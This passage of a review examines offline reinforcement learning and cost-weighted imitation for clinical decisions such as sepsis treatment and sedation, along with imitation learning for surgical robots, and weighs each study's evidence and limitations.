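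The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, lining up their records at the first flag. The two groups had similar organ-failure scores and estimated risks beforehand. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, and doctors had often given treatments that the networks rated well below the best five of the 25. This suggests that some dead-ends were avoidable but doesn't prove it, because the ratings come from the same records as the treatments and the patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review the treatments it flagged.

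*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), a direct successor, replaces the average outcome with CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. On records of 6,188 sepsis patients, it raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separated patients who died from those who survived (0.5 is no better than chance), was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original.

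The attention to worst cases may not explain most of this gain. When the only outcomes are death and survival, an exact CVaR depends only on the probability of death. A 5% risk becomes a 50% risk among the worst tenth of outcomes. This makes warnings come sooner but adds no information about which patients are in danger. A penalty that makes estimates more pessimistic for poorly supported treatments was enough to raise the original method's AUC to 0.77. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths.

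Other methods learn which states are unsafe and penalize them. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) does this for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. In its sepsis experiments, the learned policy stopped recommending excessive doses and sudden dose changes.

### Filtering and weighting doctors' decisions

Two recent projects come closer to cost-weighted imitation. Perera and colleagues' system, Smart Imitator, first separates doctors' poor decisions from the rest. In one version for sepsis, a decision gets a point for each of three bad signs four hours later: a higher organ-failure score, lactate rising above 2, and blood pressure falling below 65. The system labels the decision as poor if it scores above the average for patients in a similar condition. It compares similar patients because a very sick patient may get worse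 even with the best treatment.

The system then trains policies that represent good, mixed and poor decisions, infers a reward function that ranks them in that order, and uses it for reinforcement learning. Damage that takes more than four hours to appear doesn't affect the labels, so the harm from excess fluid could go unnoticed. The labels also don't distinguish a slightly poor decision from a disastrous one.

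Perera and colleagues tested the system only on patient records. For sepsis, they estimated a mortality rate of 11.9% under the system, compared with 14.8% for the best rival method and 21.4% for the doctors. For patients with type 2 diabetes, whose treatment included insulin, the estimated share with high blood sugar at the end was 58%, compared with 66% for the best rival and 74% for the doctors. But the effective sample was only 860 of 37,915 treatment decisions for sepsis and 302 of 5,452 for diabetes. The researchers also cite the low mortality of patients whose doses matched the system's advice as evidence for the system, but a policy of never treating anyone can pass the same test.

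Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, weights each decision separately. The method, CCHAL, multiplies two numbers. The first is the decision's share of the credit for the patient's outcome, with similar decisions in similar states getting similar credit. The second is a measure of how critical the state is:

C(s) = JSD(P⁺, P⁻) / log 2

P⁺ and P⁻ are the treatments given in the 15 most similar moments from patients who avoided septic shock and from patients who didn't. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of treatments are the same and log 2 if they have nothing in common. To reduce confounding, CCHAL compares only patients who started at the same level of risk.

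Like other weights based on recordings, this measure misses dangers that every expert handles correctly, so C is zero if all doctors give the same essential drug. The measure can also be misleadingly high when doctors treat the sicker patients in a risk group differently from the others.

Islam tested CCHAL on records from two hospital systems and MIMIC-III. The score was the overlap between the policy's treatments and the doctors' treatments, where 1 is perfect:

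| Method | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMES, an earlier method | 0.744 | 0.517 | 0.883 |
| CCHAL | 0.794 | 0.605 | 0.890 |
| CCHAL without the measure of criticality | 0.545 | 0.468 | 0.769 |

Criticality seems to matter a lot, but without it CCHAL does worse than THEMES, which never used it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much criticality would add to a method that already works well. Agreeing with doctors is also a different goal from helping patients survive. In one case, CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the doctor began it. The earlier treatment could have helped the patient or been unnecessary, and we can't tell which from the record.

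None of these studies tested its policy on patients, so they provide little direct evidence that cost-weighted imitation improves clinical care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment closer to clinical practice, which used doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for sepsis, in 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can show how advice affects prescriptions, but not whether patients would live longer.

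### The cost of death, disability and overtreatment

Researchers usually set the costs, sometimes with advice from doctors. According to *medR* (2026), a common choice is a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. Other researchers reward improvements in an organ-failure score, which gives feedback sooner but treats the score as the goal.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) shows how much the choice of costs can matter. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies for pain relief and sedation on records from 47,144 intensive-care stays. Both policies were penalized for departing from the doctors' doses, so they combined imitation with costs. One policy's costs included only pain, while the other's also included death up to 30 days after discharge.

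On separate test records, both policies were associated with less pain. Patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.12), while those whose treatment was closer to the policy with an added penalty for death were less likely to die (−0.32). The policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. Adding the penalty changed which patients' treatment the policy resembled, but the correlations could partly reflect how sick the patients were, so they don't show that either policy would change mortality.

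For the second policy, death had ten times the cost of maximum pain throughout a stay. If the discount on later costs is ignored, removing that pain entirely would justify up to 10 percentage points more risk of death under these costs. Many patients and doctors would probably reject this trade, even though a ratio of ten to one may sound cautious.

*medR* warns that counting later deaths can also mislead a policy. If a patient dies 60 days after discharge, the policy may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But stopping the count at discharge misses delayed harm. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) adds that survivors of critical illness differ greatly in their later health, while a reward based only on survival scores them all the same.

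Suppose an aggressive treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 18% but raises the risk of lasting disability from 5% to 15%. If death is assigned a cost of 100, the aggressive treatment is better only when disability is assigned a cost below 20. Patients may disagree about what that cost should be, and a policy trained with a single cost can't reflect their different views.

The cost function can also easily leave out overtreatment. Islam cites a survey in which doctors estimated that about a fifth of medical care in the United States is unnecessary. If only death has a cost, training doesn't discourage painful or expensive treatments that make no difference to survival. Plain imitation would also copy doctors' unnecessary treatments.

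### Surgical robots

Surgical robots can practise on tissue instead of patients, which removes the main obstacle to interactive training. SRT-H (2025), an autonomous surgery system that follows natural-language instructions, learned by imitation with expert corrections. This approach resembles DAgger.

Corrections show the robot what to do, but not how much harm its own movement would have caused. Researchers could measure that harm on tissue outside the body by letting the robot make a doubtful cut, having a surgeon take over, and recording whether the surgeon could still complete the procedure. This would be almost the same method that AggreVaTe uses. The measurements would still miss some harm, because tissue outside the body can't reveal an infection or a slow bleed that appears days after an operation.

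Robots that assist a surgeon may be a more modest starting point. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose imitation methods on suture following, which means managing the thread while a surgeon stitches, and concluded that this kind of assistance is feasible. The surgeon can correct a slack thread at once, but a wrong cut may be impossible to undo.
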